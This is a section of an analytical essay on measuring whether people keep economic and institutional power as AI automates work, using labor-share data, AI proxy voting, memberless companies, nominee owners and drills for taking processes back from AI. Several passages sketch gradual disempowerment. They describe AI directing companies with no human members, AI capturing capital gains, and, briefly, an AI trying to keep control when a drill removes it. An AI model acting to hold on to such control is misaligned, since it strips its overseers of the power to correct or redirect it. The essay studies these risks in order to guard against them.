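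Revisions are another source of dispute. At the end of June, Scheid (2026) gave the latest US figure as 54.1%, but by August the Bureau's series showed 53.7% for the first quarter. Talking Points Memo found that a record low published in January had disappeared after revision. A government that had closed data centers in response to that low would have acted on a mistaken figure.

### Whether wages carry influence

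The case for using the labor share is that wages give people power, because workers can bargain, households can spend, and governments need the tax revenue from wages. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes, boycotts, donations and the choice of whom to work for among the ways people use economic power to steer society.

Phillips calls the labor share a barometer of whether workers or owners have the upper hand. That is roughly right for a whole economy over several years, but bargaining power depends on what would happen if workers left, and the share measures only what they earn while they stay. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of a country's income but could ground all its flights by walking out. Office workers whose employer has already tested software that does their jobs may earn full salaries for another year even though threatening to quit would no longer help them, so the share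 would start to fall only after they had lost their bargaining power.

Spending matters because companies make what people will pay for. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US GDP, and it is funded mainly by wages. But people also spend pensions, dividends and government benefits. If wages in the example economy fell from 60 to 40 and the government made up the difference with benefits of 20, people would have the same amount to spend. Their income would be less secure, though, because a government can cut everyone's benefits with one vote, while thousands of separate employers rarely cut everyone's pay at once.

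Being able to buy more is also different from being able to buy a larger part of what exists. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 and wages rise from 60 to 80. Workers can buy a third more than before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 40%. For goods that companies can produce in any quantity, the rise in wages is what matters. For land, energy and other things in limited supply, workers now bid against owners who have three times as much money as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and the labor share shows it better than wages do.

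Workers' share of tax revenue depends on how the government taxes each kind of income. If it takes 30% of wages and 20% of other income, the example economy yields 18 from wages and 8 from the rest, so workers supply 69% of the revenue. If wages fall to 40, each source yields 12 and workers supply half. Revenue drops only from 26 to 24, a gap that a small tax increase could close, but the government now needs workers' cooperation less and that of people with other income more. It is much harder to establish whether the government would then listen less to workers. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so income like oil revenue does not always weaken voters. Such income may be more dangerous where institutions are already weak.

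Spending is the tightest of the three connections, and bargaining is the most likely to weaken before the labor share changes. A falling labor share is therefore a fair reason to suspect that people are losing economic power, but a steady share is weaker evidence that they are keeping it.

### When wages keep up with automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what would happen to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into tasks of different complexity. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time, and people do the tasks above it. Wages depend on whether automation, which pushes people into fewer tasks, outpaces the building of machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

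A simplified version of such a model shows how the race works. Let a be the fraction of tasks that machines do, K the quantity of machines and L the number of workers. Suppose that every task is necessary and that extra work on one is a poor substitute for missing work on another. With a convenient choice for how poor a substitute it is,

1 / output = a²/K + (1 − a)²/L

labor share = output × (1 − a)²/L

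These formulas hold while workers are at least as scarce as machines. Once machines can do everything, a worker and a machine are interchangeable, and output is K + L. The table starts with machines doing half the tasks, K = 1.5 and L = 1, and keeps the number of workers fixed. The results are rescaled so that output begins at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines, compared with the start | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
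|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 60% | 1 | 104 | 42 | 40% |
| 60% | 2.25 | 156 | 94 | 60% |
| 100% | 10 | 667 | 42 | 6% |

In the second row, companies have spread the same machines over more tasks. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and wages fall by almost a third while output barely grows. In the third row, companies have also built more machines. These produce so much in the automated tasks that human work becomes the bottleneck, and wages rise by more than half. A regulator who watched only the labor share would see 60% in both the first and third rows and could not tell that machines had taken over a tenth of all tasks.

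In the last row, people are no longer scarce for any kind of work. Wages settle at the cost of having a machine do the same work, and adding more machines raises output but not pay. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result in a more general model, in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replace a person and labor's share of GDP goes to zero.

According to Korinek and Suh, whether an economy gets there depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If it has none, there is always some work machines can't do, and wages can rise indefinitely as long as automation is slow enough. If there is a limit, perhaps because the brain can only do so much computation, the automation threshold eventually passes it. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes a baseline scenario in which full automation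 takes 20 years. Growth then settles at 18% a year and the labor share falls dramatically. An aggressive scenario reaches the same outcome sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues based their own chart of wages on the baseline scenario, in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor reassurance. The labor share should give an earlier warning because it falls as automation proceeds, but the warning might still be short. Chan and colleagues, citing work by Gans and Goldfarb (2026), expect human labor to become more valuable just before full automation, when people are needed only for the few tasks that are bottlenecks for everything else.

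In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham considers which of the two worlds we live in. Nottingham quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), who answer the idea that new jobs are evidence of limitless human tasks by arguing that these jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompting a chatbot, for example, consists of deciding what you want, typing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before chatbots. Nottingham credits Trammell with a second, more damaging point. If some tasks stay human and wages stay high, companies have a strong reason to automate exactly those tasks, so the labor share could fall even if complexity had no upper limit. This argument seems sound, though it doesn't establish how quickly anyone would succeed.

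Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as priests and judges, even after machines can do them. Enough reserved jobs would keep labor scarce and wages rising, but society would forgo a growing amount of output. Nottingham dislikes the idea because people in those jobs could collect money for blocking better alternatives. A binding floor under the labor share would create the same pressure less openly, since a government close to the floor could comply by reserving jobs for the groups that lobbied most effectively.

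### AI and jobs so far

Studies that tried to isolate AI's effect on workers disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by more than a tenth in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Both could be right, because a freeze on junior hiring would barely affect the pay of people who already have jobs. An indicator could easily miss such a freeze, since people who are never hired don't appear in dismissal records and have no job to strike from. Both studies also cover AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

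The labor share itself provides a further clue, because it can be split into parts:

labor share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

According to the Bureau's August release, hourly pay in the business sector rose 3.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.1%, and the price of output rose 4.7%. On these figures, the labor share lost about 3% of its value. Growth in output per hour accounts for roughly two-thirds of that loss, and prices that rose faster than pay account for the rest. In the nonfarm business sector, output per hour has grown since late 2019 only at its average rate since 1947. It should have jumped if AI were doing the work of large numbers of people.

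The JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, whom Phillips quotes, also finds that returns on capital moved to a higher level around the pandemic, before capable AI agents existed. AI could still be contributing, for instance if workers who fear replacement accept smaller raises. Later revisions also changed the figures somewhat, with FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series showing annual falls of 1.8% in the second quarter and 1.6% in the third. The data are consistent with AI having begun to reduce hiring, but they do not show that it caused the record low.

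### A steady share without influence

Anyone who has to keep the labor share above a floor can start by relabeling profit as wages. The owner of a small company can usually choose whether to take money out as salary or as profit. If owners in the example economy relabel 3 of their 40 in profit as salary, wages rise from 60 to 63 and the share rises to 63%, even though everyone works, earns and decides as before.

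US tax law has already encouraged many business owners to report what is really pay as business profit. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share since 1978 to this practice. A binding floor on the labor share could therefore produce a quick recovery on paper if it gave the same owners a reason to report that income as pay again. Tax authorities have rules on reasonable salaries, but they designed those rules to protect revenue and would have to police misreporting in both directions at once.

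Make-work also raises the labor share. National accounts generally value government services at what they cost. If the government takes 10 from profits and pays people to sign forms that an AI has already completed, recorded output rises to 110 and wages to 70, so the share becomes 64%. The form-signers would have incomes to spend, which is worth something, but they would gain nothing by going on strike because the AI already does the work.

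A few very high salaries can hide losses by everyone else. Suppose the best-paid 1% of workers earn 6 of the 60 and everyone else earns 54. If the top group's pay rises to 26 and everyone else's falls to 34, the labor share is still 60%, but the other 99% have together lost more than a third of their income. An office could reveal this loss by publishing the labor share without the top 1%, because that share would fall from 54% to 34%. Excluding the top 1% would also weaken the incentive to relabel profit, since the owners with the most profit to relabel would often be in that group.

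In other cases people lose pay without losing much influence. Suppose automation cuts wages from 60 to 30, and a public fund that owns half the country's capital divides 35 equally among all residents. Households now receive 65, more than before and more evenly divided. They can still refuse bad jobs, support causes and influence what shops sell. A labor share floor of 50% would forbid this arrangement, although many people would prefer it to the old one. How much influence residents kept would depend on who ran the fund and whether residents could replace them.

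A fall in the labor share can also reflect a choice. If people grow richer and decide to retire at 55, total wages fall and pensions rise. The labor share would then fall, just as it would under mass unemployment. For these reasons, a floor under the labor share alone would be a bad law. The measure is much more useful as a trigger for an inquiry, especially alongside median household income, the employment rate and the share of capital income that ordinary households receive.

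### AI's share of output and of research spending

The labor share cannot separate AI from buildings, land or monopoly profits, because all of them fall in the part of income that does not go to workers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose a separate AI share of GDP. This share is hard to calculate because people and AI usually produce things together.

Suppose a consultant could earn 40 a day alone, an AI system could earn 10 alone, and together they earn 100. The consultant's firm pays 5 a day for the AI. There are several defensible ways to calculate how much of the 100 to attribute to the AI.

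| Rule | AI's part of the 100 |
|---|---|
| What the firm pays for it | 5 |
| What it could produce alone | 10 |
| The average of its value alone and its value added to the consultant | 35 |
| What the firm would lose without it | 60 |

The firm would also lose 90 without the consultant, so if statisticians used the last rule for both, they would attribute 150 to a job worth 100. The averaging rule always adds up to the job's value, but it requires knowing what each could do alone, which no firm records. Accountants can observe only payments, and these can move in the wrong direction. If competition halves the price of AI and the firm uses it just as much, the AI's share falls from 5% to 2.5%. AI that a company builds for itself, or gives away free, involves no payment.

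Investment figures can also mislead because they include imported servers. Fortune (2026) reports that net US imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server adds nothing to US GDP, because the amount added to investment is subtracted again as an import. The server's later work does add to GDP, but it is mostly counted within the sales of banks, shops and software companies. Anyone setting a national ceiling on the AI share would also have to decide which country to credit with the output when the chips come from one country, run in another and serve customers in a third.

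Chan and colleagues propose a narrower and more practical measure, the capital share of AI research and development, which they define as spending on computing divided by total spending. They think companies could calculate it relatively easily and suggest that governments collect it confidentially. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, mainly staff, its capital share is 80%. A rise might mean that the company is replacing researchers with AI.

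The capital share can also change for reasons other than automation. If the company doubles the size of its training runs, computing costs $16 billion and the share rises to 89%, even if the same researchers make all the same decisions. If the price of chips halves, the share falls to 67%. And if rival companies bid up the pay of star researchers, the share falls even while automation continues. Chan and colleagues recommend combining their metrics, and two others would help here. If the number of researchers fell and the company shifted computing toward running AI systems internally, that would be much stronger evidence of automation than the capital share alone.

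### The labor share as an official goal

Governments have made the labor share an official aim before, though without penalties. In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. The UN later chose the labor share of GDP as indicator 10.4.1, to track a promise to adopt policies that bring greater equality. The promise sets no minimum share. According to the ILO's 2024 update, the world's labor share fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and had not recovered by 2024.

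China has been more explicit in its five-year plans. The plan for 2011 to 2015 called for raising labor's share of income before taxes and benefits, and the plan for 2021 to 2025 repeated the aim, but neither set a number. The share rose by several points in official data in the years after 2011. It is hard to attribute the rise to the plan, because the supply of rural workers willing to move to factories was shrinking and services, which pay out more of their income in wages, were growing. Local governments also raised minimum wages, so policy may have contributed.

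*The factor income distribution in China* (Bai and Qian, 2010) traces most of a sharp drop in the country's labor share between 2003 and 2004 to a change in accounting. Statisticians had stopped counting the income of self-employed people as pay and started counting it as profit. If a binding floor on the labor share had been in force, this change would have put China in violation, and reversing it would have been the easiest way to comply.

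## Measuring human control of institutions and capital

People who no longer earn much from work could still hold power by owning the machines that replaced them. If households owned every company, they would collect the profits and could tell the managers what to do. But ownership gives them only nominal control, the legal right to decide. Effective control is the ability to change the outcome, and it can disappear while the ownership records stay the same.

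### What to count at each level

Norway's oil fund owns roughly 1.5% of all listed shares worldwide, according to TradeArabia. The Norwegian state legally owns the money. Parliament, the finance ministry and Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the arm of the central bank that invests the fund, have the right to direct it. But they can change the fund's course only if people at NBIM can still choose companies, place trades and cast votes when they disagree with their software. Legal ownership and the right to direct the fund are easy to look up, but only a test would establish whether people can still do these things.

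| Institution | Who owns it | Who may direct it | What to count for effective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Shareholders | Board and executives | Decisions that the board can reverse, and how long a reversal takes |
| Pension fund | Members, through trustees | Trustees and investment managers | Assets that people can move, and votes they can change, without the software |
| Ministry | The state | Ministers and officials | Services that staff can run or alter by hand |
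| Army | The state | Chain of command | Operations that commanders can halt, or that soldiers could stop by refusing |

Records of ownership and authority are plentiful for companies, investment funds and governments. Companies keep share registers and name their directors in public filings, and US funds report each year how they voted. Governments publish laws and budgets, and US federal agencies also list their uses of AI. For armies, the public has little beyond policy statements, such as the Pentagon's requirement that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Figures for effective control are scarce for all of these institutions, because an institution whose software works has little reason to find out what it could do without it.

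Even a count of ownership has to separate property that people control from property they only benefit from. Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that only "discretionary property", which its holder is free to invest, gives political power. A nurse with $200,000 in a pension scheme may be as rich as a neighbor with $200,000 in a brokerage account, but only the neighbor can decide which companies get the money. If households own all of a country's shares but hold 60% of them through funds that others manage, human ownership is 100% and discretionary ownership is 40%.

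### Funds that let software vote

Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers and executive pay, mostly by proxy, meaning someone else casts the vote for them. People who own shares through a fund usually leave this to the fund's manager. Many managers have relied on proxy advisers, firms that study the proposals and recommend how to vote. Two of them, ISS and Glass Lewis, had about 97% of the market by 2024, according to Banking Dive. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), a division director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that proxy advisers could influence companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". Effective control had therefore already shifted away from legal owners before AI played any part.

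In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm announced that an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ would replace these advisers for its votes at US companies. The tool analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich et al., 2026), it also manages the voting and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. People still formally have the final say, because J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global Proxy Voting Guidelines* make a human proxy administrator responsible for votes, together with portfolio managers and other staff. But the bank's staff have taken back some control from the two outside firms only if the managers study Proxy IQ's recommendations instead of accepting whatever it proposes.

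Daly welcomed such tools. ESG Dive reports that he described an AI agent that could compare hundreds of companies' proposals with a client's values almost for free, provided that someone trained it and oversaw its output. But he said AI that can carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). A regulator could easily write that limit into a rule, but an AI whose recommendations nobody ever rejects affects the outcome as much as one that casts the votes.

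Agreement between people and software is hard to interpret because most shareholder votes are routine. NBIM's *Long-term value* reports that Norway's fund voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 meetings in 2025 and supported 94% of management's proposals. A program that always sided with management would have matched the fund on 94% of those votes without reading the proposals. An auditor should therefore concentrate on the roughly 6,400 management proposals that the fund did not support and find out who first objected. NBIM publishes each vote next to management's recommendation and gives a reason when the two differ, but an entry that cites the fund's voting guidelines does not show whether a person or a program applied them.

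A large owner could afford a real human review of these votes. At 15 minutes each, 108,325 proposals would take about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for 15 or 16 people. The fund would need more people in spring, when many companies hold their meetings, but the cost would still be tiny for an investor of its size.

Owners can also lose influence by not voting. In December 2026, the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that managers of index funds and other passive strategies may agree with their clients not to vote, or only to abstain. They may also use mirror voting, in which the fund votes in the same proportions as other shareholders, as EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) explains. Suppose index funds hold 30% of a company, and other funds that all follow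 the same AI's advice hold 36%. If the index funds stop voting and everyone else votes, the AI's followers cast 36 of the 70 votes, or 51%, which is enough to decide every ordinary resolution. Mirror voting has the same effect. The AI would gain control of the company although nobody had sold a share or given it new authority.

A third option in the guidance, pass-through voting, lets the fund's investors decide. Almazora (2026) notes in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that index fund investors have been seeking more say. Vanguard (2026) reports that more than half a million investors now take part in its version, which covers about $4 trillion in assets. They choose a voting policy rather than deciding each vote, much as the loan officers in the earlier example wrote rules for a program to apply. An indicator could count this as human direction if a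 different policy would have produced different votes.

### Boards, ministries and armies that depend on AI

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. One vote settles only close decisions, so the AI that writes the board's briefings may matter more than the one with a seat. A law could reserve board seats for humans, as some countries reserve them for women, without affecting the briefings. To measure how much a board depends on AI advice, an auditor could have a separate human team brief half of the directors on a sample of upcoming decisions. If the two halves regularly favored different options, the choice of adviser would be having a large effect on the directors' decisions.

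An AI can also have a title without much control. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would make state contracts free of corruption. A later decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Officials had written the procurement rules, and it remained unclear which decisions, if any, had moved to the software. An indicator that counted ministers would have recorded a loss of human control that may not have happened.

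Ministries are more likely to lose control through dependence. Ireland's health service shut down its computer systems in May 2021 after a ransomware attack. Hospitals went back to paper and canceled many appointments, and the service took about four months to fully restore its systems. The minister and officials kept their legal powers, but for weeks they could not run the service normally. The systems were ordinary software that stored and moved information. If staff had also relied on AI to decide who needed treatment, paper would have been a much poorer substitute.

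The best-known military case is Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army replied that the system only organized intelligence and that analysts had to examine every target independently. People approved the strikes in both accounts, but whether their approval could have changed anything is disputed, and outsiders cannot settle that without the army's records.

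### Companies without human members

The institutions discussed so far all have human owners, but software might also come to control property without one. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of US business. Someone forms an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, gives it assets, and then resigns. The company is still a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue, but only the program directs it.

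Many US statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule in some states, or that two LLCs could each become the other's only member. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer replied that courts would not read the statutes this way, since legislators plainly expected companies to have people behind them. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, expects such companies to be hard to stop, because states compete to register businesses and a company can move to the state with the loosest rules. Courts have barely tested the question. A 2021 Wyoming law let some companies choose management by algorithm, but those companies still had members.

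The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Each law also denies it to animals or natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. These measures would stop a court from treating a program as an owner in its own right. They do much less to prevent Bayern's method, in which the program directs a company and the company is the legal person.

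They also do not affect power that involves no ownership. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already act as de facto centers of power, for example when they screen job applicants or approve loans. It proposes treating such systems as actors in society alongside people, states and enterprises, and stresses that this does not require making them legal persons.

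### Owners in name only

A legislature could block Bayern's route by requiring every company to have human owners. The cheapest way to comply would be to hire nominees, people who hold property in their own names but follow someone else's instructions. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets does whatever its AI decides. It pays 20 people $5,000 a year each to hold 5% of its shares apiece and sign away their voting rights in advance. The company is then 100% human-owned, at a cost of $100,000 a year, or 0.01% of its assets.

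Governments have tried to find out who directs nominees by keeping registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Since 2016, Britain has required most companies to name anyone with significant control, such as a holder of more than 25% of the shares. The campaign group Global Witness examined the register in 2018 and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who appeared to control more than 6,000 companies between them. Britain began to require identity checks in November 2025, which should remove the young children from the register but will not detect a real adult who follows someone else's instructions. Each of the 20 nominees would also fall below the 25% threshold unless someone discovered they were acting together.

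Setting up the company would be easy too. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. An AI system could send the same emails. Many countries have tightened their rules since, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to beneficial-ownership registers in 2022, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it.

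A register could still help if inspectors tested the people listed on it. An inspector might ask a randomly chosen owner to explain the company's business, then have the owner order a small payment or replace a director. A nominee who had signed away the votes could not carry out these actions. But the register would also need a place to record that software directs the company, because Britain's register has categories only for people and legal entities.

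### Whether owning capital preserves power

Millidge (2025) argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that people would lose control of the economy even if a government solved the nominee problem and they really did own all the capital. Millidge bases this argument on a comparison with the landed aristocracy, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Within 100 to 200 years they had at best a minor role, even in countries where nobody took their land by force.

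In the 1870s, about 7,000 families owned some four-fifths of the land in the British Isles. Imports of cheap grain then cut farm rents, voting reforms weakened the landowners' hold on the House of Commons, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto laws. The new fortunes came from factories, railways and finance. Millidge gives several reasons why owners of the old kind of capital rarely capture the new kind:

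- New technology creates new forms of capital, and the old owners do not know which will pay.
- Owners cannot spread their money over the whole economy, because index funds hold established companies while much of the growth comes from new ones.
- To capture all the gains, investors would have to know what each borrower could earn and charge accordingly. A landlord could do this with a wheat field, but not with an unfamiliar factory.
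- Newcomers reinvest what they keep, so even a small leak compounds.
- Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and AI managers would widen the gap.

If a constant fraction ℓ of the growth on human-owned capital leaks to AI systems instead of going to the owners, the human share of all capital halves after 1/ℓ doublings of the economy. The table assumes that the economy grows 18% a year and so doubles about every 4.2 years. Korinek's baseline scenario reaches this growth rate after full automation.

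| Part of growth that leaks to AI systems | Doublings until humans own half | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 420 |
| 10% | 10 | 42 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |

Millidge thinks newcomers probably take more than half of the value created in today's economy, which would make the last row the most accurate. But today's newcomers are people, and the human share can fall only if the gains go to AI systems that can keep them, through either a company without members or nominees. If founders and rival investors collect the gains instead, ownership stays with humans but may become concentrated among very few of them.

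One commenter on Millidge's essay argues that people who own AI systems that reliably serve them would be like aristocrats who owned a share of the capital and had an equal share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. This is probably the best reply, because the actual aristocrats lost out to people with goals of their own. But it depends on alignment being solved and on companies gaining no advantage by going without the solution.

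One commenter disputes the history, pointing out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. By one 2019 estimate, the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England. Another commenter replies that this counts only the families that survived, since most European nobles lost their position altogether. Even the surviving families fit Millidge's argument about power, because they kept their estates but lost control of government. Millidge also accepts that people might live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrank toward zero.

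Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses nearly the opposite forecast, in which AI freezes the distribution of wealth. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return, and today's owners keep their share of wealth indefinitely. That seems too simple, because AI advisers cannot buy shares in a company whose founders do not need outside money. But the difference between the return on human-owned capital and the growth rate of all capital is still worth measuring. If the return stayed below the growth rate for years, the share of capital owned by humans would be shrinking.

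Millidge's point about managers matters most for measurement because it implies that people could pass the point of no return while they still owned nearly everything. Human ownership might not fall to a set floor until it was too late.

### Whether the state needs people's work

Governments hold capital too, and they might need their citizens less as they collect more from AI. Kulveit and colleagues borrow this rentier-state argument from studies of oil states. Oil production employs few workers, many of them foreign, and the money reaches the government through a handful of companies. A ruler who controls that income can buy support, pay police and ignore everyone else. AI could have the same effect in countries with no oil if most government revenue came from a few companies that ran data centers.

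The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001, using data on 113 states, that states that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo replied in 2011 that Ross had compared different countries, which may have been undemocratic for other reasons. When they followed the same countries over many decades, they found no sign that oil income made them more authoritarian. In 2014 Andersen and Ross answered that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and began keeping the profits. That is plausible and fits the theory, but it leaves fewer years of evidence.

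Krugman calls the broader resource curse, the claim that resource-rich countries do worse in the long run, familiar but controversial. He notes that most discussion of it has concerned small or poor nations. Applying either claim to a large, rich democracy is therefore a stretch. But even oil states need people as soldiers, engineers and officials, and AI could replace them too.

This argument is a reason to track the share of state revenue that depends on people's work. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, an average of about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social contributions, and roughly 30% comes from taxes on consumption. It is hard to decide how to count the consumption taxes, as the example of a simplified government with revenue of 100 shows.

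| Source of revenue | Now | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and contributions on wages | 50 | 10 |
| Sales taxes that people pay out of wages | 20 | 4 |
| Sales taxes that people pay out of benefits | 10 | 26 |
| Taxes on companies and other income | 20 | 60 |
| **Share that depends on work** | **70%** | **14%** |

Statisticians have to trace each tax payment to its source, because the sales tax that people pay out of government benefits gives them no leverage. That tax is the government's own money coming back, and a government that cut the benefits would lose 26 in tax but save far more. If statisticians counted all sales taxes as coming from people, they would include this 26, and the share would fall only from 80% to 40%. Surveys of household income make it possible to trace the payments to within a few points.

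A government could also keep the figure high by taxing wages more heavily, so a minimum share could hurt the workers it was meant to protect. The figure is more useful as a warning, alongside a count of how many people the state needs for its other functions. Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has sometimes mattered more than taxpayers' money. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. An army of autonomous weapons under one commander would have no soldiers who could refuse, even though a human would still be giving the orders.

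### Drills for taking control back

The measures so far leave recoverability, people's ability to take a process back, mostly to guesswork. An institution could measure it directly:

recoverability = assets or functions that named people can redirect within 30 days without the AI / all assets or functions

Redirecting something means making it do something new, for example by moving money to a different investment or changing who qualifies for a benefit. Keeping the old process running by hand would be easier, but it would show less about human control. The table gives results for an imaginary $100 billion pension fund whose trustees can legally redirect all of it.

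| Holding | Value ($ billion) | Redirected in 30 days with the AI | Redirected in 30 days without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds and cash | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Listed shares | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Loans to private companies | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Property | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 64 |

The fund's recoverability is 64%. Of the missing 36 points, 20 are unrelated to AI and arise because most office buildings cannot be sold within a month. The other 16 come from dependence on the software. Listed shares account for 10 of these, because the staff cannot place all the trades by hand in time, and private loans account for 6, because the staff can no longer value most of the loans themselves. A regulator should therefore publish the 20 and the 16 separately. Otherwise the fund could raise its score by selling property while remaining just as dependent on the software.

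For a ministry, the result depends heavily on trained staff. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 benefit claims a month, and each takes two hours to process by hand. If 400 trained staff each work 140 hours a month, they can process 28,000 claims, or 56%. If the agency keeps only 100 of them, the figure falls to 14%, even though the minister's legal powers have not changed and the agency may be paying claims faster than ever. Norway's fund is heading toward a similar choice. It plans to halve manual processes and create "digital colleagues" for routine tasks, according to European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated strategy*. This may well free people for better judgment, but they would also need those manual processes as a fallback.

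An outside inspector should choose the function and the date, give a few days' notice, and bring an instruction that the staff have not seen. The institution then blocks its AI systems for the people taking part, including those inside vendors' software. The function passes only if the instruction takes effect outside the building, so that money arrives in the right account or the shareholder vote changes. To limit the harm from failure, the institution could work up in stages:

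1. Staff carry out the instruction on a copy of the records while the AI runs the real service.
2. Staff redirect a small part of the real thing, such as 1% of a portfolio or one local office.
3. Staff run a whole function for several days, with the AI ready to take over if someone is at risk.

An army would rarely get past the first stage with live weapons, but it can run exercises in which commanders lose the AI and receive new orders. The military already prepares for losing other technology. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam GPS.

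Institutions would game drills as well. A fund might secretly switch to a second AI, so inspectors would need to watch the staff at work. It might also keep a small crew just for the drills. That would be less of a problem than most gaming, because the rule is meant to preserve a crew that can redirect the assets. Inspectors would have to check that the crew was large enough to handle every function at once, not just the one they had picked.

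A single fund also runs its drill while every other fund is working normally. It can sell $40 billion of shares in 30 days because others are ready to buy them, and it can borrow staff or hire consultants. If a fault in a widely used AI model forced a hundred funds to do the same in one month, most would manage far less. Regulators could test for this with a joint paper exercise in which every fund submits its planned sales and a central team works out which would find buyers. It would be much harder to rehearse against an AI that was trying to keep control, because a drill removes the AI beforehand, and removing it might be the hardest part of a real dispute.

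## What happened when other society-wide statistics became binding targets

No government has yet required anyone to maintain a minimum level of human influence, so most of the tricks described so far are predictions. But governments have made other statistics binding targets, and there is a long record of what happened under some of them.

| Target | Who had to meet it | Where the figures came from |
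|---|---|---|
| Budget deficit of at most 3% of GDP | EU governments | The same governments |
| Limits on hospital and ambulance waits | About 600 health service organizations in England | Mostly the same organizations |
| Boards with at least 40% of each sex | Norway's public limited companies | A public register of directors |
| Cap on total sulfur dioxide emissions | About 3,200 US power-generating units | Mostly instruments in the smokestacks |

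### Four ways a proxy fails

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can stop tracking its goal once someone acts on it.

An imperfect measure partly reflects luck, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for good luck. If true quality and luck vary equally across hospitals, a hospital that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than average. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of English health targets, note that death rates among surgeons' patients are so low, at about 2%, that one extra death transforms a surgeon's result for the year. If 100 equally good surgeons each performed 100 operations, about 13 would have no deaths by luck alone, and about 14 would have at least four, twice the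 average. A regulator who ranked banks on a single test with 100 planted errors would also mistake some luck for quality.

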